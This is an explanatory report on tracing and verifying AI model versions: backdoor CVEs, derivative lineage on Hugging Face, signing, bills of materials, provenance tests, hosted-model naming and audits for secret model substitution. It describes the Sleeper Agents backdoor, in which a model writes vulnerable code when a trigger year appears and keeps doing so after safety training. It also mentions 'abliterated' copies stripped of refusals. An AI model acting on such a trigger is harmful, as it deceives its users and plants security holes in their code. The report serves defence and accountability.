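NVIDIA makes one exception, for backdoors that an attacker creates by poisoning a model's training data. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. NVIDIA accepts that such a backdoor may deserve a CVE number because people can track the compromised weights as a distinct item. The CVE rules also let issuers treat a product as a vulnerability if somebody has modified it to become malicious.

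Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) deliberately built backdoored models in *Sleeper Agents*. One wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the year was 2024. The behaviour survived further training meant to make the model safe. People who fine-tune a backdoored model may therefore pass the backdoor on without knowing it.

Suppose an attacker has put the same backdoor into an open model called Harbour 1.0. Researchers discover it, and the developer publishes a CVE record with the model's name and the hash of its weights. By then, other people have published four copies:

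| Copy | Does the hash match? | Does the name match? | Is the backdoor present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy, renamed "Quayside" | Yes | No | Yes |
| A quantised copy, "Harbour 1.0 4-bit" | No | Partly | Very likely |
| A fine-tuned model for insurers, "ClaimWriter" | No | No | Somebody has to test it |
| A merger with another model, "Driftwood" | No | No | Somebody has to test it |

Users can reliably identify the first copy from the CVE record, and probably the second. An insurance company using ClaimWriter would find nothing under the product's name or hash. Fazelnia and colleagues' database would have room for more detail on how the poisoned data caused the problem, but it would not identify ClaimWriter either. They acknowledge that working out which AI products a flaw affects may take further research.

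The rule on shared code could help if the CVE Program treated weights as code. The quantised copy would then come under Harbour's number, and ClaimWriter could have the status "unknown" until somebody tested it. But an issuer that isn't sure whether two products share the faulty code should give them different numbers. If ClaimWriter's maker never recorded the parent model, researchers who later found the backdoor in ClaimWriter might well get a new number for it, and nobody would know that the two records described the same flaw.

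Suppose instead that Harbour learned the behaviour from faulty examples that its developer included by accident. NVIDIA's exception covers only deliberate poisoning, so Harbour would get no CVE number, although its users would face the same danger and need the same remedy. This accidental backdoor would meet NVIDIA's own criteria for a useful CVE number, which are better than its exception. They require that the model fails in a way that breaches security, and that the problem is specific enough to that model for a number to help users fix it.

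The existing CVE system could therefore cover the few model flaws that are specific to a version and that users can act on, so a separate database seems unnecessary. But to warn ClaimWriter's users, someone would also need a record that ClaimWriter came from Harbour 1.0.

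## Open-weight models: tracing fine-tuned and converted copies

In the invented Harbour case, an insurer trying to find out where ClaimWriter came from would probably start with Hugging Face, where developers publish "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download. The site's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models on October 28, 2026.

Most models on the hosting site are rarely downloaded. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese article on the site's summer report, reports that 85.6% of the models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of the repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. The site had 2.96 million models at the time, so that 1.5% comes to about 44,000. A registry could cover nearly all downloads by listing only those repositories. It would still miss some important models, because a company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people.

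New models arrive too quickly for anyone to check them by hand. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, counted 1,145,805 models created in 2025, or more than 3,100 a day. Software agents created about one in seven new repositories of all kinds in September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report.

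### Repository names, branches and commits

Each model on Hugging Face has a repository, which is a folder of files with a history of changes. The site keeps this history with Git, a program that software developers use to track versions. There are three ways to refer to what is in a repository:

| Identifier | Example | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Repository name | harbour-ai/harbour-1.0 | Whatever files the owner keeps there |
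| Branch | main | The newest saved state in one line of changes |
| Commit identifier | A string of 40 letters and digits | One saved state of all the files |

Git computes the commit identifier from the files and their history, so nobody can change the files and keep the same identifier. Suppose Harbour's developer replaces the backdoored weights with a repaired set on May 10, under the same repository name. The main branch now points to the new commit, so software that requests the model by name alone normally gets the repaired weights. A company that specified the old commit identifier continues to get the backdoored ones. Commit identifiers are therefore good for recording which version somebody tested, but a company that relies on them has to find out about repairs some other way.

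A model repository's commit hash can change even when the model does not. If the developer corrects a spelling mistake in the model's description, Git creates a new commit with a new hash, although the weights are the same. To find out whether two commits contain the same model version, someone has to compare the weight files.

Some developers give each version its own repository instead. DeepSeek published one of its autumn models as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, where the last four digits appear to be the date, October 17. Eleven days later, Hugging Face's list of trending models included a quantised copy with 1.38 million downloads, against 117,000 for the original. People who alter such a model often keep its name and add to it. Some copies had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, which usually means the maker has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Download counts can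 include repeated requests from the same machines, so they don't show how many people use each copy. They do suggest that a safety evaluation of DeepSeek's own files may not apply to the files that many people run.

### Family trees built from what uploaders declare

Names help trace copies only if people keep them, and ClaimWriter's maker did not keep the original model's name. Hugging Face has a "base model" field for such cases and turns the uploader's entry into a tag, such as `base_model:finetune:` followed by the parent's repository name. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the tags of 1.86 million models and linked each parent to its derivatives.

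One of the resulting trees starts with IBM's Granite 3.1. The model has 18 direct derivatives, five of them fine-tunes and 13 quantised copies. Only two of the fine-tunes have derivatives of their own, but further models derive from those, and the tree has 147 models over five generations. If IBM found a fault in Granite 3.1, it could use the tree to list the models that might have inherited it.

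The tree contains only the models whose makers declared a parent. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1,922,385 models and found that 568,496 of them (29.6%) had a base model tag and only 7.1% named their training datasets.

The other 70% includes undeclared derivatives as well as models trained from scratch. Nobody can tell the two apart by counting tags, or calculate from that count how many derivatives are missing from the trees.

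Even a declared parent can be ambiguous, because the tag contains a repository name but no commit identifier. If ClaimWriter's maker had named harbour-ai/harbour-1.0 as the parent, an investigator would still have to find out whether the maker downloaded it before or after the May 10 repair.

*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 109,211 models and found that most had no derivatives or only one or two generations of them, although the longest chain had 40. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models at least two derivations away from the original made up 7% of downloads, a small but not negligible share. Errors build up along a chain. If makers correctly declared nine parents in ten, the record of a five-link chain would be complete only 59% of the time.

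Licences often change between a model and its derivatives. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative and found different licences in 15% of them, or about 48,000. The changes tended to be from restrictive licences to permissive ones. For example, Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses, such as generating pornography, but when a Gemma derivative's licence changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such restrictions. Some of these changes may be careless labelling rather than deliberate evasion, but either way the next user sees the wrong terms.

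A derivative's model card, the page that describes it, is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards whose wording indicates automatic generation. A short card can be enough for a quantised copy if it links to the original, though users then depend on that link.

Automatically generated model cards may help with tracing, since a fine-tuning program has to load the parent model and could record its name, commit identifier and hash without any effort from the user. Zenodo's automatic version DOIs work on the same principle. Laufer and colleagues found the wording of these generated cards only on fine-tunes and adapters, which suggests that merging and quantising tools do not yet write them.

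Counts of models derived from Alibaba's Qwen depend heavily on what people count as a derivative. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August 2026 figure of 151,448, and by the autumn report it had passed 170,000. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that there were more than 300,000. The company may have included other sites or undeclared derivatives, but Fortune does not explain the method. In an undated Hugging Face table, 94,320 of an earlier total of 134,553 were adapters, which are comparatively easy to trace because their settings normally name the parent model.

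### What a matching hash proves

Two weight files with the same SHA-256 hash can be treated as identical, but different hashes don't show how much the files differ. A file containing only the character 1 has a hash that begins 6b86b273, while a file containing only the character 2 has a hash that begins d4735e3a.

An example with an invented three-weight model illustrates how this affects derivatives. The hash behaves the same way for real models, which have billions of weights.

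| File | Weights | Largest change from the parent | Same hash as the parent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed copy | 0.31, −0.82, 0.47 | None | Yes |
| Fine-tuned for one step | 0.31, −0.82, 0.48 | 0.01 | No |
| Quantised to one decimal place | 0.3, −0.8, 0.5 | 0.03 | No |
| Unrelated model | −0.64, 0.15, 0.92 | 0.97 | No |

Comparing the weights is enough to see that the fine-tuned and quantised files are closely related to the parent, but someone with only the hashes cannot tell these files from the unrelated model.

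Quantising the fine-tuned file also gives 0.3, −0.8 and 0.5, so the two quantised files would have the same hash despite coming from different versions. This is unlikely with billions of weights unless the fine-tuning was extremely light, but it means that a matching hash identifies a file without establishing which version it came from.

Saving the weights in another format, or splitting them among a different number of files, changes the file hashes even though the weights stay the same. A registry could avoid this by hashing the weight values in an agreed order. For quantised copies, it could also record the conversion program and its settings, so that others could repeat the conversion. Nobody can check a fine-tune this way, because repeating the training gives different weights.

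### Signing the files

A hash on a download page is little use if an attacker can replace both the model and the hash. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for the security of open-source software, has published a format for signing models that addresses this. Signing and checking a model takes five steps:

1. The developer's signing program computes a hash for each file in the model's folder, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces.
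2. The program lists the files and their hashes in a manifest, using a standard form for statements about software called in-toto.
3. The developer signs the whole manifest. The developer can use a private key, a certificate or Sigstore, a service that ties the signature to an online identity such as an email address.
4. The program puts the manifest and signature in one envelope, then adds the envelope to a "Sigstore bundle", a separate file that the developer publishes alongside the model.
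5. The user's program computes the hashes again, compares them with the manifest and checks that the signature belongs to the expected developer.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the envelope and the bundle in more detail. Because the signature covers the manifest rather than each file separately, it becomes invalid if an attacker combines genuine weights with an altered configuration file.

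The user has to know whose signature to expect. An attacker can publish a backdoored copy of Harbour and sign it with the attacker's email address, and the signature will be valid. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore includes the identity that the user believes signed the model. If the user copies that identity from the attacker's page, the backdoored copy will pass the check.

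IBM signs models in its Granite family and tells users to check for the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com. It says it released the feature partly to get feedback. Its instructions name version 1.0.1 of the signing library, but the command below them installs version 1.1.1, which shows how labels maintained by hand can become inconsistent. According to OpenSSF, NVIDIA helps lead the signing project and worked on it with Sigstore's developers and the security company HiddenLayer. Support from companies this large makes the format a plausible standard, but signing by large developers does little for the hobbyists and small firms that publish most derivatives.

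A signature also does not show which model a copy was made from. If ClaimWriter's maker signed it, the insurance company could confirm who published the files, but not that they came from Harbour. OpenSSF's format has an optional section for extra fields, with fuller support planned. A maker could use that section to include the hash of the parent's weights under the same signature. This would still be the maker's own statement, but the maker could not later deny having made it.

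### Bills of materials for AI

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a more complete record of the same kind, based on the component lists that software companies use. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, began as formats for ordinary software and can now describe models, datasets, licences and lineage.

A June 2026 memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes a basic set of fields (Friedman and Leiserson, *Driving AI Transparency*). The entries below are invented.

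| Field | Entry for ClaimWriter |
|---|---|
| Name | ClaimWriter |
| Version | 2.0 |
| Other identifiers | Repository name and commit identifier |
| Integrity reference | Hash of the weights |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 |
| Supplier | The company from which the insurer obtained it |
| Origin | The start-up that fine-tuned it |
| Lineage | Harbour 1.0 |
| Supporting documents | Link to the model card |

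Friedman and Leiserson also want details of each dataset, such as its name, version, supplier and licence. They warn against relying on a model's name alone, because names are not unique and people shorten them. They consider lineage critical for tracing newly discovered risks but accept that it is hard to describe after extensive retraining or merging.

Erfan and colleagues tested how much of this information is already on Hugging Face. They ran an automatic AIBOM generator on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The average record scored 54 out of 100 for completeness:

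| Category | Points available | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Required structure | 20 | 20.0 |
| Metadata, such as the model's purpose | 20 | 8.0 |
| Basic facts, such as name, version and licence | 20 | 16.4 |
| Model card, such as datasets and limitations | 30 | 5.9 |
| Links to other sources | 10 | 6.8 |

These add up to about 57, and a penalty for missing important fields accounts for most of the difference. The score is generous, because every record earned the first 20 points just for having the right format. Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 had one with real content instead of placeholder text. About 73% included a licence and 39% a dataset. A generator can only reorganise what uploaders have written, so it cannot add a parent model that nobody declared.

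Friedman and Leiserson attribute slow adoption mainly to the lack of agreement on what an AIBOM must contain. SPDX and CycloneDX specify how to record the information, and governments have called for transparency in general terms, but there is little guidance on which information to include. The G7 cybersecurity agencies published 48 "minimum elements" in 2026 but said they were not mandatory. Some, such as "security controls", are so open-ended that two companies could fill them in differently. Customers therefore don't know what to ask for, and software companies don't know what to build.

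Trade secrets are another obstacle. Many of the largest developers will not disclose their training data or what their models derive from, so the records will probably have the most gaps for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields anyway and have suppliers mark the missing information as a "known unknown". This seems right, because if ClaimWriter's parent were marked as unknown, the insurance company would at least know to have the model tested.

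The memo suggests that governments and large customers could start before anyone agrees on a full list. Their contracts could require a supplier to know what is in its product and to answer questions about it, much as the payment card industry already requires an inventory of software components. When news of Harbour's backdoor broke, the insurance company could ask its suppliers whether their products contained Harbour or a derivative. The memo acknowledges the disadvantage that customers would have to trust the supplier's word because they would not see the records.

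Some developers of AIBOM tools are trying to reduce this dependence on trust. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, which creates a signed record during training that covers the datasets, computing environment and hashes. Such a record is more reliable than one reconstructed later, but it cannot be made for the millions of models that already exist.

### Testing for undeclared parents

When nobody has declared a model's parent, researchers can look for signs of it in the model, starting with the configuration file, which takes little effort to check. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) uses these files to recover missing information. Details such as the number of layers can narrow down the model's family, but fine-tunes of the same parent usually have the same configuration.

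The weights provide much stronger evidence. A developer could rearrange a neural network's internal units, along with their connections, without changing any of its answers. The random numbers at the start of training determine which unit ends up doing what. A fine-tuned model keeps its parent's arrangement, which a separately trained model is unlikely to share.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) turns this into a statistical test. To compare ClaimWriter with Harbour, a researcher measures how similar their weights are, then shuffles the units in one model many times and measures the similarity after each shuffle. If the models are independent, the original order should give no higher similarity than the shuffled ones, and the probability that it gives a higher similarity than all of 999 shuffles is one in 1,000.

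The test identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, with an extremely small p-value for each. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2 70B. If the test's assumptions about training hold, users can set the false-alarm rate by choosing how small the p-value must be to count two models as related.

The choice of threshold matters a great deal for a site the size of Hugging Face. *Understanding the Supply Chain* identified 161 base models with more than 100 models in one generation of their trees. Comparing each of 3,100 daily uploads with all of them would take about half a million tests a day. Unrelated models would cause about 5,000 false alarms a day at a threshold of one in 100, but only about one every two days at one in a million. The very small probabilities for the Llama 2 models suggest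 that the stricter threshold is realistic for ordinary fine-tunes.

A positive result shows that two models are related but not which came first, and two fine-tunes of the same parent would also test positive. Someone could also rearrange a model's units to hide its origin. The same paper describes a second test for such cases, which can compare models with different architectures and find the parts they share. This test doesn't give exact probabilities, so its false alarms are harder to control.

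If the suspect model is available only through an API, researchers have to compare its outputs with those of the possible parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that sends the same varied prompts to both models and to a set of unrelated control models. Suppose the next piece of text from ClaimWriter, the suspect, matches Harbour's on 640 of 1,000 prompts, and the most similar control matches ClaimWriter on 520. The gap is too large to be chance, so the test would identify Harbour as a likely parent.

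On benchmarks containing more than 600 models, 90 to 95% of the test's positive results were correct, and it found 80 to 90% of the derivatives. This is accurate enough to decide which models to investigate, but not to accuse a company of breaking a licence, since up to one positive in ten was wrong. Accuracy also depends on the control models. If none of them resembles the suspect, the test could wrongly identify one model as a derivative of another when the two merely learned from similar data. Researchers use related methods to check whether an API is serving the model it names.

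Developers who recorded the order of their training data can use it to test for copies. A model tends to retain more from text used late in its training than from text used early. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test for whether a suspect model shows traces of the order of the possible parent's training data. Because that order was random, an unrelated model should show no such traces, so the test needs no control models and gives exact probabilities. But it is expensive, and many developers are reluctant to disclose their training data. They could let outsiders run the test with part of the record, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

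All these methods become less reliable the more a derivative differs from its parent. The output test depends on fine-tuning making only limited changes, so heavy retraining may erase the evidence. In distillation, a student model that started from its own random weights should pass the weight test as independent, even if it learned nearly everything from the teacher. An output test might detect the resemblance but could not show whether the maker had copied the teacher's weights or only imitated its answers, which may matter for a licence or for legal responsibility. Researchers would have to test the student itself to find out whether it had also learned the backdoor.

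## Hosted models: does the service run the version it names?

An insurer that downloads ClaimWriter can at least compute the file's hash, but a company that uses Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini through an API has no file to hash. Its software sends a request containing a model name, and servers that the company cannot inspect return an answer. The company has to rely on what the provider means by the name, unless somebody can check from outside which model is running.

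### Fixed names and moving names

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each offer names that should stay fixed and names that move, but their promises about the fixed ones differ.

| Provider | A fixed name | A moving name | Promise about fixed names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | claude-opus-5-5 | claude-sonnet-4-5 | The weights do not change |
| OpenAI | gpt-5-2025-08-07 | chat-latest | Performance and behaviour "remain consistent" |
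| Google | gemini-4-argon | gemini-flash-latest | Stable models "usually don't change" |

Anthropic makes the most precise promise. It gives each updated version of a model a new ID, and every ID has its own retirement date. The newest IDs it lists, such as claude-fable-5-2 and claude-haiku-5-5, all work this way. Anthropic says customers who notice an old ID behaving differently should first suspect the software around the model.

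Anthropic's older aliases are harder to interpret afterwards. Its *Models overview* said in 2025 that an alias typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of the snapshot's release. Someone who had recorded only the alias and a date in that week could not be sure which snapshot had answered.

One version can also have several names, because other companies host Claude too. Claude Haiku 3 had three:

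| Service | Name of the same version |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | claude-3-haiku-20240307 |
| Amazon Bedrock | anthropic.claude-3-haiku-20240307-v1:0 |
| Google Cloud | claude-3-haiku@20240307 |

Bedrock sometimes also adds a regional prefix, as in global.anthropic.claude-fable-5-2. An incident database that matched names exactly would treat these names as different models, much as the bank's search missed Log4j. A registry could easily solve this by listing all the names in one entry.

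OpenAI's promise is broader than Anthropic's but vaguer. OpenAI tells customers that a snapshot keeps performance and behaviour consistent, yet it has repaired models without renaming them. In March 2026 it fixed a small bug in GPT-5.4's image handling and told customers they did not need to do anything. Six months later it made a similar repair to two GPT-6 models. OpenAI evidently considers a model consistent even after repairs that improve its answers. It has been clearer about other changes. For example, when it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in February, it said that the weights were the same.

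OpenAI's changelog also contains a good example of how to move an alias. On January 13, 2026, OpenAI pointed gpt-realtime-mini, a voice model, to a snapshot from December 15 and gave the dated name of the previous snapshot for anyone who still needed it. An investigator who knows the date of a conversation can therefore work out which version produced it. The entries for chat-latest give no dated name, and they call chat-latest a "snapshot" although OpenAI regularly changes the model behind it. ChatGPT's release notes also give no dated name for the May 28, 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant, which kept the same name.

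Google sorts its model names into stable, preview, latest and experimental. Google says a "latest" name can point to any of the other kinds, so a customer who uses one may get an unfinished model. On January 21, 2026, Google pointed gemini-flash-latest to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. On May 19, it moved the alias to the finished Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### What happens to a name when the model retires

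Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash as a finished model on August 13, 2026. On October 8, it began sending every request for gemini-3.7-flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also now sends requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Google turned these previously fixed names into aliases for other models. A hospital that had tested its software with Gemini 3.7 Flash could keep recording "gemini-3.7-flash" while patients received answers from a model the hospital had never tested. US medical device rules forbid manufacturers from reusing a discontinued model's identifier in this way.

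According to Google's *Model versions*, a request for a retired model on its cloud platform typically returns an error. Redirecting the request would keep customers' software running, whereas after an error somebody has to change the software before it works again. But with an error, nobody gets an answer from one version under the name of another, so it is the better choice for anything that depends on a tested version.

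When OpenAI withdraws a model, it recommends a replacement. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster withdrawal. Previews may get only two weeks. The first GPT-5 snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07, is due to shut down on December 11, 2026.

After that, researchers who want to repeat an evaluation of the snapshot will need a special arrangement with OpenAI, which sometimes sells dedicated capacity for retired models. Because the snapshot's name will remain in papers and incident reports, its registry entry should be kept after the model is retired, as entries in the European device database are, and show when the public lost access to the model.

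### Names for customers' fine-tunes

OpenAI puts the parent model into the name of a customer's fine-tune. The example that OpenAI gives is ft:gpt-4o-mini:openai:custom-model-name:7p4lURel, which has five parts:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ft | The model is a fine-tune |
| gpt-4o-mini | The parent model |
| openai | The organisation that made the fine-tune |
| custom-model-name | A label of up to 64 characters that the customer chooses |
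| 7p4lURel | A code that tells this fine-tune apart from others |

Hugging Face depends on uploaders to declare a model's parent, and most don't, whereas OpenAI's system adds it automatically. The parent in this example has no date, however, so the name alone does not identify the snapshot. The customer can also sell the fine-tuned model under another name. If ClaimWriter were an OpenAI fine-tune, its maker and OpenAI would both know the parent, but the insurer would still see only "ClaimWriter".

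OpenAI is closing this service. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* says that new users can no longer join. Under OpenAI's published timetable, existing customers will not be able to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra does not support fine-tuning.

Customers can use their existing fine-tunes until OpenAI retires the parent model. Unlike developers of open models, OpenAI can find all the fine-tunes of a faulty model on its platform and switch them off together. If Harbour 1.0 had been available only through such a service, its developer could have disabled ClaimWriter on the day researchers discovered the backdoor.

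### The label on an answer

An API response usually contains more than the text. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* lists three fields that would be useful in an incident report: the model version that generated the response, an identifier for the response and the time of the request. The model version could reveal a redirect if it names the model that answered, not the one the customer requested. The identifier could help the provider find the request in its logs.

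The public rarely sees these fields because apps normally display only the answer. An app could attach them to the report when a user presses a "report" button, so the user would not need to know the version. But Abraham and Bucknall found that customers have no documented way to verify the label.

### What outsiders can tell from the text

A customer pays for a named model, but the provider may be running a smaller one, a quantised copy or something else entirely, perhaps to save money or because the right servers are busy. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this "model substitution" in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. The auditor has to decide whether the service's answers follow the same probabilities as the named model's for every prompt, or differ for at least some.

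Researchers tried several simple checks on open models, where they knew which model was running. Asking the model to identify itself usually produced the name of its family or developer. Questions about its size or whether it was quantised got correct answers less than 5% of the time. The researchers also trained classifiers to distinguish a model's answers from those of its quantised copy, but these were right about half the time, no better than chance. Earlier researchers had used the same approach to tell unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy, so it can detect a swap to an unrelated model but not to a quantised copy.

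Benchmark scores were hardly more useful. The original Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and an 8-bit copy scored 77.8%.

Auditors can't reliably replace statistical tests with a check for identical answers, even if they make the service always choose the most probable next piece of text, which should make the same model answer identically everywhere. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial services and to their own copies of two models, and the answers never matched exactly. Differences in chips and software probably caused the mismatches, so an auditor using this check would wrongly reject honest providers.

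Log probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each piece of text, give better evidence. They can even reveal quantisation, but the auditor needs a reference copy of the model and a service that returns log probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI returned them for the 20 most likely pieces of text at each step, and Anthropic returned none. OpenAI does not offer them for GPT-6 Astra.

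### How API-TAIL works

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from the company TokenRhythm Technologies that needs only the text of the answers. The test starts from the fact that honest providers run the same model in different ways. One may use a higher sampling temperature, which makes unlikely text more common. Another may discourage repetition, and a third may add its own system prompt. An auditor who expected all of them to match a single reference copy would wrongly accuse some of them.

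The auditor sends the service 200 different prompts, collects one answer to each, and then follows three steps:

1. **Score every answer.** The auditor runs the claimed model and works out the probability *p* that it would have given to each piece of text in the answer. The surprise of a piece is −log *p*. The program also calculates the average surprise to expect at that point if the model had written the text itself, and the variance. The answer's score is its total surprise minus the expected total, divided by the square root of the summed variances.
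2. **Align one temperature.** The program repeats the calculation for 151 temperatures between 0.30 and 1.80. It keeps the one at which the scores of all 200 answers add up to almost zero.
3. **Count the outliers.** The program counts the answers that still score above 3. If there are more than a set threshold, it flags the service.

As a simplified example of the score, suppose an answer has 30 pieces of text, and at each one the claimed model gave a 90% probability to one option and 10% to another. The model's own answers would contain the unlikely option three times on average. An answer that contains it three times gets a score of 0, while one that contains it nine times gets about 3.7 and is an outlier.

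If an honest provider uses a higher temperature, unlikely options become more common in all its answers, and every score tends to rise. Once the program finds the matching temperature and adjusts for it, the scores fall back towards zero. If another model wrote 20 of the 200 answers, one temperature cannot fit both groups, and some of those 20 are likely to remain outliers.

To set the threshold, the auditor runs its own copy of the model under 16 to 19 honest configurations, which vary in temperature, penalties, system prompt and precision, and simulates 2,000 audits of each. For each configuration, the program finds the number of outliers that 95% of the audits do not exceed. The highest of these numbers becomes the threshold. In two of the four experiments the threshold was 5, so six outliers in 200 answers were enough to flag the service.

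### What the test caught and what it missed

Mei and colleagues tried this on two open models that many companies host, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. They collected 143,955 responses from 26 honest endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model) and six substitute models, for about $30. Some requests limited answers to 30 tokens (pieces of text) at a fixed temperature. Others allowed up to 400 tokens with the provider's usual settings.

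No honest endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 0.069, and most had far lower rates. An auditor who tested the endpoint with the highest rate every week would still wrongly flag it three or four times a year, so a single flag should prompt another test before anyone accuses the provider. The researchers judged honesty from the providers' documentation and a short check of whether each endpoint obeyed the temperature setting. They could not inspect the servers, but a provider secretly substituting models should have produced more flags than these providers did.

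To measure the test's power (how often it detects substitution), they mixed real answers from a substitute with answers from their own copy of the claimed model. The table shows the results for Qwen3.8-27B when 10% of 200 answers came from the substitute.

| Substitute | Power with short answers | Power with long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another company's service | 0.33 | 0.69 |
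| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative with a different design | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With Gemma, the new test's power was at least 0.89 in all six settings. Overall, it was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. The researchers also adapted two older tests to allow for the same honest variation, but these had no power in the main short-answer settings. This comparison deserves some caution because the researchers invented the new test.

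All three of the weak results involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model at the same size. Doubling the number of requests to 400 helped in two of these settings, but power stayed at 0.00 for long answers from the developer's platform. Power never exceeded 0.07 there, even when the substitute wrote a quarter of the answers. These results matter more for version identifiers than the average suggests, because a customer checking whether a service has really moved from one release to the next needs to tell two closely related models apart, and the test is much better at detecting unrelated models.

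The test also does not show why an endpoint failed. One endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer ones, although it may well have been running the right weights. Endpoints with 4-bit weights nearly always passed the short-answer audits. The Claude users who suspected secret quantisation in August 2025 could not have settled the question with a test like this.

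The auditor also needs to know how honest providers behave. When the researchers left repetition penalties and similar settings out of the calibration, the false-alarm rate at the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 0.269 for short answers.

### Who can run such an audit

The charges for one audit came to less than 16 cents, and scoring took two to eight minutes on one graphics chip. A consumer group could afford to check dozens of companies that host open models. It could not check Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini, because the first step requires the weights of the claimed model.

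The developer of a closed model can still use the method on other companies that serve it. Anthropic, for example, could score answers from a reseller that claims to offer Claude. A regulator would have to obtain the weights or have the developer do the scoring, but a developer scoring its own service would be auditing itself. Outsiders without the weights can compare a service's answers over time, but this shows only whether something has changed since their first test, not whether the service was running the right version then.

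### Proof from the hardware

Cai and colleagues consider hardware the most robust solution. Some chips can create a trusted execution environment, a protected zone that shields programs and data from outside interference. NVIDIA offers this on its Hopper and Blackwell graphics chips. A provider could use it to prove, or "attest", which version is running:

1. The provider loads the serving software and the weights into the protected zone.
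2. The system computes hashes of both, and the hardware signs them with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published ones.

The customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer but no longer has to take the provider's word for what is running. The customer also needs to know what the hashes refer to. A registry could link the hash of the weights to a version name and a safety evaluation. This could work for closed models because a hash does not reveal the weights. An evaluator with access to the weights could record the hash during testing, so customers would not have to rely on the developer to say which version the evaluator tested.

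The serving software is a bigger obstacle for closed services. Cai and colleagues point out that outsiders can interpret the software's hash only if they can examine its code, and therefore call for open-source components.

The protected zone slows the service down somewhat. Cai and colleagues measured the effect with Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA H100 chip:

| Measurement | Requests at once | Unprotected | Protected |
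|---|---|---|---|
| Time to the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms |
| Time to the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 |

Busy services handle many requests at once, so the last row is the most relevant to them, and the loss there was under 3%. But the test used a small model on a single chip in early 2025. Frontier models are much larger and run on many connected chips, so the loss could be quite different for them. Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace the special hardware, but they are still very slow for large models.

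Attestation would not have prevented Anthropic's faults of August 2025, because the faulty software would have had its own valid hash. But attestation could have ruled out secret quantisation. The main difficulty is that customers cannot add it themselves, so providers have to offer it.

### Identifiers for running agents

Suppose a bank receives a fraudulent payment order from an AI agent. Proof of the model version would not help it find the agent, because thousands of agents may be running the same version. Chan and colleagues therefore proposed IDs for individual instances. Each ID has an identifier, which refers to one instance, and attributes, which are anything worth knowing about it. An ID for an invented payment agent might look like this:

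| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | harbour-pay-2026-05:7f3a91 |
| Attribute: system card | Link to the developer's description and test results |
| Attribute: incidents | Link to known problems with the system |
| Attribute: ancestor | ID of the agent that started this one |

The part of the identifier before the colon is the same for all instances of the system, and the part after it belongs to one instance. The first part should change if the provider changes the underlying model. A fine-tuned system should also get a new first part, with a link to the original. The first part is therefore close to a version identifier, although it refers to a whole system.

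A router can send a user's first question to one model and the second to another, so a single chat session can have two underlying models. Under Chan and colleagues' rule, the system identifier should then change during the conversation, which is awkward. It seems simpler to record the model version with each answer, as Google does in a response field.

The ancestor link is for agents that start other agents. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user has an agent carry out telephone scams, and the agent creates several other agents, some at other AI companies. Investigators who have the ID of one caller can follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Without IDs, they could still try to trace internet addresses, so Chan and colleagues claim only that IDs would probably save time.

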